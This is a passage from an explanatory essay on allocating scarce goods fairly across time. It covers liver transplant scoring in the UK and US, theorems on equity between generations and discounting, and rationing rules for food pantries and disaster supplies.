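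Attia and colleagues also found that the score could favour older patients over much sicker younger ones. In their modelling, it predicted more benefit for some older patients who were not sick enough to join the list than for many younger patients with severe disease.

The five-year horizon helps to explain this. Wendy, at 30, might gain forty years from a liver, but the score counts only the 0.9 years that fall within the next five. Victor might gain ten years in all, and the score counts 2.5 of them. In the joint response that PSC Support published, seven patient organisations argue that the limit understates the benefit to younger people. They accept that the designers lacked longer-term data at first but say that more is now available.

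Whether the shift was unfair is less clear. Attia and colleagues found that after the change, death rates became equal across ages and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. If older patients were previously more likely to die waiting, moving some livers to them corrected that inequality but created another. An allocator may approve of the result if the goal is to reduce deaths on the list, but probably not if the goal is to increase total years of life.

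The patient organisations also object to the score's complexity. They say each factor's weight is unclear, and they want independent experts to review the calculation. Complexity has also caused practical problems. An untested change in September 2019 altered which patients appeared in the matching results, and NHS Blood and Transplant took eight days to remove it. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although this factor had been statistically significant in the models for patients without cancer.

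NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme in 2025. The British Liver Trust invited patients to contribute, saying that the scheme had received positive responses but had also raised concerns (*Your voice matters*, 2025). PSC Support later said in *NLOS* that the draft recommendations would move the scheme back towards need. The new score would include quality of life and would no longer use age as an unadjusted factor. Patients would be able to calculate their own priority and appeal against it.

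A score based on need would help young people who are very ill, but it could also send livers to patients who have little chance of surviving long with them, which is the problem that expected benefit was supposed to solve. Quality of life is also hard to compare across diseases, as PSC Support acknowledges. Someone with constant itching and someone with repeated infections may both be desperate, but no agreed scale exists for ranking them.

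Changing the rules raises a question of fairness between earlier and later patients, because someone who has waited three years under the old score may fall behind new arrivals under the next one. PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. It wants centres to keep their discretion over the other livers until the new system has proved fair. Some of its members got their transplants through that discretion after long waits. It also says that some adjustments to the current scheme were still not in place more than five years after approval.

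The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the scheme was moving into implementation under Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the researchers on the study of age. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) says that its statisticians are helping to carry out the changes without disadvantaging any patients. That will be difficult while livers are scarce, because any new ranking that moves some patients up must move others down.

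### American rules and who gets on the list

The United States ranks most adults waiting for a liver by need, measured as their estimated risk of dying within three months. For kidneys, waiting time matters much more. The kidney rules introduced in 2014 count it from the start of dialysis, even if a patient joined the list later. This matters for fairness between early and late arrivals, because a patient whose doctor was slow to refer them no longer loses credit for the time they spent on dialysis before joining. The same rules give the fifth of patients likely to live longest after a transplant priority for the best fifth of kidneys.

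The lung rules that took effect in 2023 combine several principles into one score out of 100. Need and expected survival after a transplant count for up to 25 points each. Children get 20 points, and patients whose blood type, height or immune system makes a match difficult can get up to 15. The remaining points depend on how easily the lungs can reach the patient and whether the patient has donated an organ. Officials can change the balance between need and benefit by adjusting the weights, but they still have to decide how to weigh a child's priority against an adult's more urgent need.

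All these rules rank only people who are already on the list. McNulty (2026), in *Insurance, Region, and Ethnicity Drive Gaps in Liver Transplant Access*, reports large differences in who gets listed. Patients with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, made up 24.7 per cent of those listed for a liver in states that had expanded the programme and 10.6 per cent in states that had not. At two large centres in Texas they made up 0.2 per cent. Some of the gap between states is expected, since expansion gives more people Medicaid, but that can't explain why the Texas figure is so far below the average for other states without expansion.

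Transplant registration also varies by region. Relative to deaths from alcohol-related liver disease, the Northeast had 2.6 times as many registrations as the West. The argument that rich and poor are both able to wait is much weaker if the poor are less likely to be admitted to the waiting list.

Records of organ offers can't show this problem because they begin when a patient joins the list. A study described in the Health Research Authority's *Equity of access to liver transplantation in the UK* will examine how social and demographic differences affect registration as well as offers and results. Without data on people who never registered, a scheme can appear to treat early and late patients equally even though some late patients were not referred until they were too ill for a transplant.

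## Treating all generations alike

The fifth view gives the welfare of future people the same weight as that of people alive today. Anyone managing a fishery, a forest or a supply of effective antibiotics has to plan for people who will live two hundred years from now. Those people can't bid or queue, and nobody can ask them what they need. A transplant service may overlook patients who never joined its list, but it doesn't have to plan that far ahead.

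The case for treating all generations alike extends the argument from solidarity. Nobody chooses which century to live in, and an illness in 2300 will hurt as much as the same illness now. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) traces the idea to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that the time at which someone exists "cannot affect the value of his happiness". The mathematician Frank Ramsey thought that any argument for preferring one generation to another came "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

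Most of the people who will ever live may not exist yet. Asheim (2016), in *Lecture 1 on distributive intergenerational justice*, estimates that about 15 people have lived in the past for each person alive now. About a million people will live in the future for each person alive now if the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years with a stable population of about a billion. Economists therefore often model the future as an endless sequence of generations. They usually represent each generation's welfare with a single number and assume that the same people will exist whatever the allocator decides.

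### A cake for endlessly many generations

Suppose an endless series of generations must share a cake that never spoils and never grows. If each generation eats 1 per cent of the original cake, it runs out after a hundred generations and later ones get nothing. Any other equal share above zero also uses up the cake eventually. The only equal division gives everyone nothing and wastes the cake, so any plan that feeds anyone is unequal.

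One compromise is for each generation to keep a fixed fraction λ of what it receives and pass on the rest. Algaba, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues (2026), in *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income*, study rules of this kind. The generation that comes i steps after the first gets

λ(1 − λ)ⁱ.

If λ is 10 per cent, the first three generations get 10, 9 and 8.1 per cent of the cake. A smaller λ makes neighbouring generations' shares more equal but leaves the early generations with less. If λ is zero, no generation gets any cake, because each one passes all of it on.

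Maximising total welfare, with equal weight for everyone, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a generation's welfare is the square root of its share of the cake, so that the first bites add the most welfare. Dividing the cake equally among N generations then produces a total of N × √(1/N) = √N. A hundred generations get a total of 10, and ten thousand get a total of 100. Dividing the cake among more generations always raises the total, but if there are infinitely many generations, an equal share for each is zero.

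No plan for dividing the cake is best. Whenever two generations have different shares, moving some cake from the larger share to the smaller one raises the total benefit. A best plan would therefore have to be equal, but the only equal plan gives every generation nothing, which is the worst plan. Judging plans by their worst-off generation does not help, because shares must eventually get arbitrarily close to zero, so every plan is as bad by that standard as throwing the cake away.

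### Two axioms and an impossible score

Forests regrow and investments pay returns, so most resources are less hopeless than the cake. The main theorems in this field therefore leave resources out and compare streams of welfare, written (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where x₁ is the welfare of the first generation. They start from two axioms:

- Strong Pareto: if no generation is worse off in one stream than in another, and at least one is better off, the first stream is better.
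- Anonymity: swapping the welfare levels of two generations does not change how good a stream is.

Anonymity covers any finite number of swaps, but extending it to infinitely many has strange results. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, compares a stream in which 99 of every 100 generations are well off with one in which only 1 of every 100 is. Both contain infinitely many well-off generations and infinitely many badly-off ones, so an infinite rearrangement can turn either stream into the other. An axiom that covered such rearrangements would make the two streams equally good.

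Even with finite swaps, the two axioms favor sustaining welfare across generations. In the economies Asheim considers, where savings grow, they imply that any plan under which welfare ever falls can be improved. If welfare falls from 8 in one generation to 4 in the next, the earlier generation could live on 4 and save the rest, leaving its successor with more than 8. Anonymity makes (4, 8) as good as (8, 4), and Pareto makes the new plan better than (4, 8), so the new plan is also better than the original.

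Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no consistent ranking that compares every pair of streams can satisfy both axioms and also be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in welfare cannot overturn a clear preference. An allocator might be willing to drop continuity, since it is a technical condition. Even then, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003, no formula can satisfy both axioms while giving each stream a numerical score, with higher scores for better streams.

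Their result holds even if each generation is simply well off or badly off. The idea of the proof is to construct more streams than the number line has room for:

1. Label each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction once. The labels might start 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4.
2. For any number s between 0 and 1, let x(s) be the stream in which the generations with labels below s are well off and the others are badly off.
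3. Let y(s) be the same stream, except that the first badly-off generation is now well off. By Pareto, y(s) must score higher than x(s), which leaves a gap between the two scores.
4. Take a larger number t. Endlessly many labels lie between s and t, so x(t) has endlessly many more well-off generations than x(s), while y(s) has only one more. If x(t) does not already include that one, anonymity allows a swap that moves its good fortune to a generation that x(t) does include. By Pareto, x(t) then scores higher than y(s).

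The gap for t therefore lies entirely above the gap for s, so no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so every number between 0 and 1 must have a different fraction in its gap. There are too few fractions for this, because fractions can be put in a numbered list and the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a ranking without scores can satisfy both axioms. He started with the comparisons that the axioms require and extended them to every pair of options. The extension relies on the axiom of choice, a mathematical principle that guarantees certain choices are possible but gives no method for making them. Lauwers and Zame separately proved that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking, so an allocator can't follow one.

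Zame also claimed that any such ranking would leave almost all pairs of streams tied. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, found an error in that argument and proved that some of these rankings have almost no ties. The error doesn't affect Zame's result about explicit descriptions.

All these conflicts arise only with an infinite horizon. If there is a last generation, adding up everyone's welfare satisfies both axioms and gives every plan a score, whether there are ten generations or ten million. The theorems still matter even though humanity will probably not last forever, because nobody knows which generation will be the last, and a cake divided equally among ten million generations leaves each with almost nothing, much as it would with infinitely many.

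### Discounting the future

In *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) survey attempts to escape these results. Each requires giving something up, as an example helps to show. Suppose a village lives by fishing a lake. If the present generation fishes heavily, its welfare is 8 and that of every later generation is 4, which we can write as (8, 4, 4, …). If it fishes lightly, the welfare levels are (6, 5, 5, …).

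Economists usually discount. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived this method from a short list of conditions, including continuity. It gives each stream the score

(1 − β) × (u(x₁) + βu(x₂) + β²u(x₃) + …),

where u converts a generation's level of well-being into the quantity to be added up, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The lake's figures already measure welfare, so u can leave them unchanged. At 3 per cent a year, a person living a century from now counts for about 1/19 as much as a person today. If a generation lasts 25 years, β is about 0.48. Fishing lightly costs the present generation 2 points, and the gains to all later generations are worth 0.48 + 0.23 + 0.11 + …, or about 0.91. The village should therefore fish heavily, although this makes endlessly many generations worse off.

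Discounting violates anonymity, and the extent depends heavily on the rate. Lauwers reports that a dollar invested today for people 200 years from now must return at least 16 dollars to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year, and at least 206 dollars at 2.7 per cent.

Under discounting, the best plan can be to destroy a resource that could last for ever. In an example from Lauwers, people can cut a forest at a sustainable rate, which gives every generation 0.25. Alternatively, n generations can live on 0.1 while the forest expands, the next n can cut it down and enjoy 1 each, and everyone after that gets zero. The second plan scores (1 − βⁿ)(0.1 + βⁿ), which reaches 0.3025 when βⁿ is 0.45, more than the 0.25 from sustainable cutting. A discounting planner who can choose n will therefore cut the forest down. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and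 Tungodden, 2012) describes a similar result in a standard model of capital and exhaustible resources, where any positive discount rate undermines the welfare of distant generations even though a sustainable path exists.

Koopmans preferred on ethical grounds to treat generations alike but accepted discounting for mathematical reasons. He later said that denying distant generations a permanently higher standard of living was "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin", because providing it would require a much lower one now. Kenneth Arrow stated the same worry more precisely, arguing that equal weights could require the first generation to give up almost everything, because the undiscounted gains from an investment that benefits endlessly many generations outweigh any finite loss.

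Arrow's objection has force for a poorer village that can either stay at (5, 5, 5, …) or make an investment that leads to (1, 6, 6, …). With equal weights, the village should invest, even if each later generation would gain only a hundredth of a point. But the objection assumes that later generations will be at least as well off as the present one, and in the lake village they are poorer. As Lauwers notes, the objection doesn't justify discounting when growth gives way to decline.

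A more modest proposal is to discount only for the risk that humanity will die out. Future people then count fully if they exist, but the allocator allows for the chance that they won't. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year for this, which implies a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives the next century. At that rate, the present generation still loses 2 points by fishing lightly, but later generations can expect to gain about 39, so the village should fish lightly. The poor village should also invest, so Arrow's objection applies again.

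Either form of discounting gives a best plan for dividing the cake. With square-root welfare and a rate of 3 per cent a year, the first generation should eat 77 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it should eat about 5 per cent, and each later generation should get about 5 per cent less than the one before. People alive in a thousand years would then get about a seventh of what the first generation had, and the fact that their existence once seemed unlikely may not justify this to them. If the risk fades so quickly that humanity has a real chance of lasting for ever, there is again no best plan.

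### Comparing running totals

An allocator who refuses to discount can compare running totals. Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is better than another if, from some generation onwards, its total is always ahead by at least some fixed amount. Fishing lightly is 2 points behind after the first generation, 1 behind after the second, level after the third and increasingly far ahead from the fourth. This method satisfies both axioms, but it can't compare every pair. For instance, (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) is ahead of (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) after every odd-numbered generation and behind it after every even-numbered one, so the criterion ranks neither above the other.

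Overtaking also depends on the order in which people live, which Ramsey thought should not matter. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) replace anonymity with a different condition. If one plan is at least as good as another, it must remain so when the same rearrangement of people, even an infinite one, is applied to both.

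This condition and strong Pareto together rule out any complete ranking. Suppose two separate groups, A and B, each contain infinitely many people. One plan benefits only A, and another benefits only B. Swapping the groups turns each plan into the other, so neither can be better, and a complete ranking must rank them equally. The same argument applies if one person in A loses the benefit, so this third plan must also rank equally with the plan for B. But by strong Pareto, the third plan is worse than the original plan for A, which is a contradiction.

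Goodman and Lederman therefore accept that some plans can't be compared and look for the ranking that compares the most. Their method adds up the differences between two plans person by person, and ranks the plans only if the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In the lake example, light fishing brings one loss of 2 and endless gains of 1, so it ranks higher in any order. If each plan has only finitely many welfare levels, no ranking that meets their two conditions, plus a further one about mixing plans, can compare more pairs of plans.

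### Protecting the worst-off generation

Maximin ranks streams by their worst-off generation. On the lake, light fishing ranks higher because its minimum is 5 rather than 4. Under maximin, the poor village should not invest, because investing would lower the minimum from 5 to 1. Maximin also rules out even a small sacrifice by a generation that is poorer than its descendants will be. Asheim calls the result "perpetual poverty".

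John Rawls, whose name is closely linked to maximin, saw this problem and did not use the rule to decide how much a generation should save. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed a principle of just savings instead. People choose a rate of saving without knowing which generation they belong to, and they should choose one that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Poor societies save less and richer ones more, until a society can securely maintain just institutions. After that, each generation need only preserve what it inherited.

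Rawls's just savings principle would probably rule out heavy fishing if the present generation had inherited a healthy lake. It might require the poor village to make some sacrifice, but hardly one as large as a fall from 5 to 1. Rawls gives no formula for how much to save, so the principle can't settle closer cases.

A more exact rule gives priority to the worst off but doesn't depend only on the minimum. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, count how many generations in each stream are at the lowest possible welfare level, and prefer the stream with fewer. If the counts are equal, they compare the next level up, and so on. The resulting numerical score satisfies anonymity and a weaker form of Pareto, under which a stream is better if nobody is worse off and all but finitely many generations are better off.

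This method works when welfare comes in steps such as 1, 2, 3. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that no such score exists if the possible levels include a sequence that continues endlessly both upwards and downwards, as they do on a continuous scale. On the lake, the rule favours light fishing, because heavy fishing leaves infinitely many generations at level 4. But the comparison stops at the first level that holds infinitely many generations, so the streams (8, 4, 4, …) and (6, 4, 4, …) get the same score, although the second makes the present generation worse off for no benefit.

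Hammond Equity for the Future is a weaker condition. It applies when a sacrifice by the present generation raises every later generation by the same amount and still leaves the present generation better off than the later ones. In that case, it requires only that the new stream be at least as good as the old one. The condition covers the lake, where the present generation falls from 8 to 6 and the others rise from 4 to 5, but not the poor village, where the generation making the sacrifice would end up worst off.

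Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden build a family of scores on this condition. These scores discount the future in the usual way when it is better off than the present, but leave out the present generation's welfare when the present is better off. Heavy fishing scores 4 and light fishing scores 5. With β at 0.48, investing in the poor village scores about 3.4, while leaving it as it is scores 5. Eliminating the forest scores zero. The scores avoid both the neglect of distant generations and Arrow's extreme sacrifices, but they violate strong Pareto, because giving the lake's first generation 60 instead of 6 without making anyone else worse off would not change the score.

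### Plans that later generations abandon

Graciela Chichilnisky's criterion, proposed in 1996, is meant to stop either the present or the distant future from deciding everything. It combines the discounted score with the level at which welfare settles in the long run:

(1 − γ) × discounted score + γ × long-run level.

With β at 0.48, heavy fishing has a discounted score of 6.1 and a long-run level of 4, while light fishing has 5.5 and 5. Light fishing scores higher overall whenever γ is above about 36 per cent. When γ is one half, it scores about 5.3 and heavy fishing about 5.0. For the cake, the second term makes no difference, because shares shrink to zero under every plan.

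The criterion gives up anonymity and also creates a timing problem. Suppose γ is 0.3, and every generation can give up 2 points to raise all later generations by 1. The first generation's own sacrifice would take 0.40 off the combined score and add a long-run gain of 0.30, so it declines. If the second generation made the sacrifice instead, the loss from the first generation's point of view would be only 0.19, and the long-run gain would still be 0.30. The first generation therefore plans for the second to do it. But the second generation, using the same criterion, finds that its own sacrifice would bring a loss of 0.40, and leaves it to the third. Each later generation reasons the same way, so the sacrifice never happens.

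The first generation doesn't even have a best date for making the sacrifice. Postponing it always reduces the discounted loss without reducing the long-run gain, but the gain never comes if the sacrifice is never made. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra point out in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (2020) that the criterion has no best plan in Ramsey's model of economic growth for the same reason.

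A rule for comparing plans is stationary if it meets the following condition. When two plans treat the first generation the same way, removing that generation and moving everyone else one place earlier does not change which plan is better. Discounting at a constant rate meets this condition. If a rule is not stationary, either later generations will sometimes want to abandon the original plan, or the rule itself must change over time.

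Stationarity is hard to combine with equal treatment because it gives later generations less weight. If the first generation gets some fraction of the total weight, the second gets a similar fraction of what remains, and so on. Asheim and colleagues prove that if a score is continuous and stationary and satisfies strong Pareto, its ranking of two plans whose welfare levels settle down in the long run depends only on what happens before some finite date. After that date, the higher-ranked plan could lead to destitution and the lower-ranked one to bliss without changing the ranking.

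One response is to let the rule change so that plans remain consistent. Under maximin, the allocator must then keep counting past generations. If someone in the past had a welfare of 1 and no future plan leaves anyone with less, maximin ranks all those plans equally, so it is a poor guide for choosing between them.

The alternative is to keep the same rule but consider only plans that later generations will actually follow. In Ramsey's model, Asheim and colleagues find that this can lead to very different outcomes under Chichilnisky's criterion. Each generation may follow the discounted plan because it expects its successors to do the same. But generations can also agree to keep the stock of capital above a higher floor for as long as all their predecessors have done so. No generation then wants to go below the floor, because the long-run loss would outweigh its own gain. Equal concern for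 the future therefore depends partly on trust between generations.

Asheim and colleagues also proved that no score can satisfy anonymity, stationarity and two weak conditions together. The first condition is that a stream in which all generations are equally well off becomes worse if the first generation suffers a loss. The second is a minimal form of continuity. They conjectured that the conflict would remain without the continuity condition, but Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026) disproved this in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* by constructing a score that satisfies the other three.

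Their method measures welfare from 0 to 1 and uses a fixed list of thresholds, starting with 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. The stream with fewer generations below 1/2 ranks higher. If the counts are equal, the method compares the counts below 1/3, and so on through every fraction. When welfare in the lake example is scaled down to this range, light fishing again ranks higher, because heavy fishing leaves infinitely many generations below 1/2.

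The method treats all dates alike and keeps plans consistent, but the arbitrary order of its thresholds can produce harsh results. If everyone else has 0.6, it ranks one generation at 0.1 above two generations at 0.49, so it would leave one generation destitute to lift two others just over a threshold.

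## How much to leave unused so that early and late claimants fare alike

A mobile food pantry that doesn't know how many families will come has to risk either unequal shares or leftover food. People who care most about equal shares for early and late claimants will risk leftovers, while those who care most about using the food will hand it out sooner, even though late arrivals may get less.

For the pantry in upstate New York, Sinclair and colleagues worked out how much inequality and waste even the best rule has to accept. Unlike methods that guarantee a share whatever happens, theirs relies on a forecast from past visits. A truck leaves with B units of food and makes T stops. At each stop the staff count the people there and decide how much to give each of them. For a single kind of food, the three measures are:

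- Hindsight envy: the largest difference between any two people's shares.
- Distance from the hindsight share: the largest difference between anyone's share and B/N, where N is the number of people who came in all.
- Waste: the food left on the truck after the last stop. Nobody turned this food down, unlike the livers that surgeons refuse.

### Why the truck cannot avoid both envy and waste

Suppose the truck carries 1,000 units of food and makes 1,000 stops, with about one person expected at each. If attendance at each stop varies by about one person, independently of the other stops, the variations partly cancel, and total attendance varies by about √1,000, or 32 people. The fair share in hindsight therefore varies by about 3 per cent. The staff serve the first stop before they can tell whether the total will be high or low, so they will often give people there about 0.03 units too much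 or too little. In general, with T stops, no rule can reliably keep everyone closer to the hindsight share than about 1/√T, ignoring constant factors.

Waste has a similar limit. If the staff allow envy of at most L, waste must be at least of order

min(√T, 1/L).

The waste arises near the end of the route. With k stops to go, attendance may exceed the forecast by about √k people, and the truck must carry a minimum share for each of them. If they don't come, the staff can hand out the surplus, but they can raise each remaining share by only L, the permitted envy, which uses about L·k units. Roughly √k − L·k units are then left over. When L is 0.1, this amount is largest with 25 stops to go, at 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 units. In general the maximum is 1/(4L), so halving L doubles the waste. Once L falls below about 1/√T, the route has too few stops for the waste to keep growing, and it levels off at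 order √T.

The theorem shows that a rule which keeps envy within L on nearly all trips must waste an amount of this order on at least about one trip in twelve, though not on every trip.

### Guarded-Hope

Sinclair and colleagues also designed a method, Guarded-Hope, that reaches these limits apart from constants and logarithmic factors. It works as follows:

1. Before the trip, the staff make a high estimate of total attendance and divide the food by it. The result is the lower guardrail, a share that the truck can afford to give everyone even on a busy day.
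2. They add the permitted envy L to get the upper guardrail.
3. At each stop, they check whether the truck could give everyone there the upper share and still have the lower share for a high estimate of everyone at later stops. If it could, they give the upper share. Otherwise they give the lower one.
4. If the truck can't cover even the lower share at a stop, they divide what is left equally among the people there.

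Suppose a truck carries 1,100 kilos to ten stops, and the staff expect 100 people at each. They add a safety margin of 100 people, which makes the high estimate 1,100 people and the lower share 1 kilo. They allow envy of 0.2, so the upper share is 1.2 kilos. The safety margin shrinks with the square root of the number of stops left.

Suppose that exactly 100 people come to every stop. At the third, the truck has 900 kilos. Giving the upper share would leave 780, but as many as 784 people may come to the remaining seven stops, so everyone gets 1 kilo. At the fourth stop, the upper share would leave 680 kilos, enough for the high estimate of 677 people, so everyone gets 1.2 kilos. The staff can give the upper share again at the seventh, ninth and tenth stops, and the truck returns with 20 kilos. If they had given everyone 1 kilo, it would have returned with 100 kilos.

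Three of the four larger shares in this example go to the second half of the route, because the staff can release more food as the uncertainty shrinks. On an ordinary trip, Guarded-Hope therefore tends to favour people served late, though never by more than L. Staff who always drive the same route could even this out by sometimes reversing it.

For the truck with 1,000 stops and 1,000 units, Guarded-Hope with an envy limit of 0.1 can cut waste to about 10 units, ignoring constants. Sinclair and colleagues compare this with a fixed share about 0.1 units below the expected share, which wastes about 100 units. This makes the method look better than it is, because a fixed share needs to be only about 0.03 units below the expected share to be safe. That wastes about 32 units and gives everybody the same amount. The pantry can therefore choose equal shares with about 3 per cent waste, or shares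 that differ by up to a tenth of a unit with about 1 per cent waste.

### Tests with a food bank's attendance figures

The Food Bank of the Southern Tier, which runs the pantry, serves 70 sites, and its large shipments can be two or three weeks apart. Sinclair and colleagues knew the average attendance at each site in 2019 and how much it varied, but had no records of individual visits, so they simulated attendance by drawing from bell curves with each site's average and spread. An apartment complex for older people in Ithaca averaged 25.9 people per visit, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The largest site, in Avoca, averaged 314.6, with a standard deviation of 57.3.

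One set of simulations used a single good. Another used cereal, pasta, rice, meat and prepared meals, and included some people who ate no meat and others who could use only prepared food. Guarded-Hope left less food unused than a fixed cautious share did. Allowing more envy reduced waste further but moved shares away from the hindsight division. Sinclair and colleagues also tried two simpler methods, which recalculate the fair division at every stop as if future attendance will match the average. These wasted less than Guarded-Hope because they hand out everything left at the last stop, so people there get whatever remains.

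The attendance figures suggest that little food is at stake if attendance varies independently between sites. With 70 sites like Avoca, total attendance would usually be within about 2 per cent of the forecast, and a margin of twice that would hold back only about 4 per cent of the food. But a cold week or a cut in benefits could raise attendance everywhere at once. Adding sites to the route would not average out a 10 per cent rise at every site, and the simulations did not include such shared causes.

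### When needs rise together

Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, allow claimants' needs to be correlated in any way. Their main example is the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had to ration medical supplies among American states in spring 2020 as the pandemic reached them at different times. They measure a claimant's fill rate, the fraction of their need that the allocator meets, and try to make the lowest fill rate as high as possible on average. They define equality as shares in proportion to need, whereas Sinclair and colleagues aim for equal amounts.

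Their rule gives each claimant

remaining supply × current need ÷ (current need + expected future need),

up to the full amount needed. The allocator updates the expected future need each time a claimant arrives.

Suppose a relief agency has 100 tonnes of supplies. A hurricane has hit one town, which needs all 100 tonnes, and has an even chance of reaching a second town, which would then need another 100. Expected future need is therefore 50 tonnes. If the agency divides its supplies in proportion to current and expected future need, the first town gets 100 × 100 ÷ 150, or 67 tonnes, and the agency keeps 33. The lowest fill rate, or share of a town's need that is met, is 67 per cent if the storm turns away and 33 per cent if it doesn't, for an average of 50 per cent.

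No other rule has a higher average in this case. If total need were certain to be 150 tonnes, the agency could meet two thirds of it, so uncertainty lowers the achievable fill rate by a quarter. Manshadi and colleagues prove that with n claimants and scarce supplies, the rule always achieves at least (n + 1)/(2n) of the fill rate possible under certainty, and that no rule can guarantee more. This fraction is three quarters for two claimants and approaches one half as the number of claimants grows.

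The hurricane example also shows that this measure doesn't settle how much waste to accept for the sake of equality. If the agency gives the first town 50 tonnes, it treats both towns alike, but half the time it has 50 tonnes left over. It can avoid waste by giving the first town everything, but then half the time the second town gets nothing. Both policies have the same average of 50 per cent, as does any first share in between, so a planner needs another standard to choose among them.

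Manshadi and colleagues also look at each claimant's average fill rate. They consider a variant of their rule that never meets a larger fraction of anyone's need than the worst-off claimant so far has received. The variant does at least as well as the original rule on the lowest fill rate, but the last claimant in need always has that lowest rate. The original rule doesn't systematically disadvantage latecomers.

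A simpler policy is to promise everyone in advance the same fraction of their need, as the agency did at first. This can work better when total need is predictable, with a standard deviation below about 30 per cent of the average. The pantry's total attendance would vary by much less than that if its sites varied independently. But in a pandemic, planners can learn a lot about later outbreaks from the first one, and a fixed promise makes no use of that information.

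Manshadi and colleagues simulated 1,000 epidemics that spread through four neighbouring places, with supplies equal to the average total need. The standard deviation of total need was 66 per cent of the average. The lowest fill rate, or share of need met, averaged 78 per cent under their rule, compared with 83 per cent with perfect foresight and 54 per cent under the best fixed promise. That promise was to meet every need in full, which amounts to first come, first served. Their rule left less than 1 per cent of the supplies unused.

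### Food that spoils

Holding food back is riskier when it can spoil. Banerjee, Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *Online Fair Allocation of Perishable Resources*, report that perishable food makes up 35 per cent of what one North Carolina food bank distributes. Food rescue organisations in Boston and Rochester lost 2.4 and 6 per cent of what they received to spoilage.

With perishable food, equality can require waste even if the staff know exactly who will come. Suppose a pantry has 30 kilos and ten people will come on each of three days. Everyone could have 1 kilo if the food kept, but half of it will spoil after the first day. The 15 kilos that last must feed the 20 people who come later, so they can have at most 0.75 kilos each. If the first ten also get 0.75 kilos each, 7.5 kilos will rot.

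Banerjee and colleagues prove that everyone can get an equal share of the whole supply only if, at every point, the fraction of the food that has passed its spoiling date is no larger than the fraction of people who have already come. The staff must also hand out the food in the order in which it spoils. The example fails the first condition because half the food expires when only a third of the people have come. The theorem also implies that food banks need to refuse only donated food that will spoil faster than they can distribute it.

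The pantry in the example could avoid all waste by giving the first ten people 1.5 kilos each, and nobody who came later would get any less. Hindsight envy would rise from zero to 0.75, but preventing an inequality that harms nobody does not seem a good reason to let food rot.

In practice the staff don't know exactly when food will spoil, so the share they can safely promise everyone falls further. In one simulation, each unit had about a 1 in 150 chance of spoiling in each of 150 rounds. A cautious share that ignored spoilage would have been 0.89 units, but the pantry could sustain only about 0.4. When spoilage is this heavy, allowing a little more envy hardly reduces waste, because most of the loss comes from food that spoils whatever the staff do.

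Banerjee and colleagues found that handing out a pantry's perishable food faster can backfire. With more moderate spoilage, methods that didn't account for it ran out of food in more than half of the simulations. A version of Guarded-Hope with a smaller lower share, adjusted for spoilage, rarely ran out and also wasted slightly less. Because the lower share was smaller, this version needed to reserve less for later arrivals and could give out the upper share more often.

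### Whole units and partial orders

*Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is about allocating goods that come in whole units, such as ventilators and food boxes, when groups may ask for several units at once. The goal is for each group to receive, on average, at least a fraction α of what it is expected to ask for. Groups with lower priority may get a smaller fraction.

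Let R be the total expected requests divided by the supply, and suppose all groups have the same priority. If the pattern of requests can change over time, the best α that any rule can guarantee is 1/(1 + R). To see why, suppose nearly all requests come early, but there is a small chance that the last group will request the entire stock. Meeting a fraction α of the early requests uses αR of the stock on average and leaves 1 − αR. The last group is also entitled to a fraction α of its request, so α can't exceed 1 − αR.

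When expected requests equal the supply, this guarantee is one half. The allocator achieves it by refusing half of the first requests at random, even while the stock is still full. It then accepts requests more often as the stock runs down, so that every claimant gets half of what they ask for on average. If requests follow the same pattern throughout the day, there is no risk of a late surge, and the guarantee rises to (1 − e^(−R))/R, or about 63 per cent when R = 1.

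Both guarantees require the allocator to fill part of an order when it can't fill all of it. If four ventilators remain and a hospital asks for six, it gets four. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the hospital would get none, and the four might never be used. Averbakh and colleagues prove that no all-or-nothing rule can match either guarantee. But they assume every unit is equally useful, and four doses may be of little use to a patient who needs a course of six.

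They also criticise the way Manshadi and colleagues average fill rates, which counts a claimant who needs nothing as fully served. A group that rarely needs help could then get nothing whenever it asked and still have an average close to 100 per cent. The choice of measure affects how much the relief agency should hold back. It should give the first town 67 tonnes to maximise the lower of the two towns' average fill rates, but 50 tonnes if it compares expected supplies with expected need, as Averbakh and colleagues do.

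Averages of either kind are more useful to a food bank that serves the same groups every day than to a town hit by one hurricane. Sinclair and colleagues object that receiving one unit for certain has the same average as a one-in-ten chance of ten units, though most people would not consider the two equally fair.

### When the forecast is wrong

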